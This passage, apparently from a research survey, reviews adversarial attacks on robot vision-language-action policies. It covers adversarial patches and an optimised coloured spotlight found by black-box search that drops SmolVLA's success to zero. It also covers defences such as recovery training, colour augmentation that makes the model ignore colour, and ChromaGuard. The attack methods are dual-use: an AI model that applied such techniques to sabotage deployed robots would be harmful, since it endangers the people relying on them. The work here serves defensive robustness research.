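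Wu and colleagues also tried to train recovery. They collected states that the robot had reached under attack, keeping only those from which the original policy could succeed without the patch but failed with it. They recorded the actions the original policy would take in these states given a clean image, then trained a small add-on to the network to produce those actions with the patch in view. This is close to one round of ARIL, with the original, undefended policy as the expert and a simulator to produce the states.

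When the add-on took over one decision after the patch had begun to affect the robot, success on Long rose from 7.7% to 47.4%. When it took over after five decisions, success reached only 20.5%. Ordinary adversarial training on recorded images did about as well, with 48.7% after one decision and 21.8% after five. Collecting states under attack therefore brought no clear benefit, but the test isn't strong because it covered 26 episodes per training run on Long and used a single round of data collection.

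### Robustness to lighting at the expense of colour

Robust training can also remove information that the robot needs. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, attack SmolVLA, a small VLA, with a coloured spotlight. They search for the most harmful height, beam width, brightness and colour by running the policy repeatedly, without access to its weights. In simulation, the spotlight this search found reduced the success rate on the Spatial suite from 81.2% to zero, while randomly chosen spotlights reduced it to 15.4%.

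The obvious defence, randomly varying the colours, brightness and sharpness of the training images, raised success under the optimised spotlight to 78.8%. But the model had learned to do without colour, and it succeeded up to 90.5% of the time when given only greyscale images.

Watanabe and colleagues then asked a real robot for a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Under normal lighting, the undefended model succeeded in 78.8% of trials and the defended one in at most 48.8%. A robot that grasps perfectly but ignores colour would pick the right ball about half the time.

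This happens because the attack set violates the robust-expert assumption. The random changes included any shift in hue, so a red ball could look blue while the instruction still used the word "red". Ignoring the misleading cue is then the safest response, as in the game of the two corridors. A learner could in principle work out the shift from other coloured objects in view, but the training evidently didn't teach it to.

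Watanabe and colleagues' remedy, ChromaGuard, keeps the hue fixed and varies only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The robot trained with it picked up the requested ball in 95.0% of trials under normal lighting and in 88.8% under the spotlight. They write the training objective as a min-max problem but approximate the inner maximum with random draws, because a proper search would take too much computation for a VLA, so no attacker takes part in the training. The spotlight result also goes beyond the variations covered in training, since a coloured spotlight changes the apparent hue of objects, which ChromaGuard never does.
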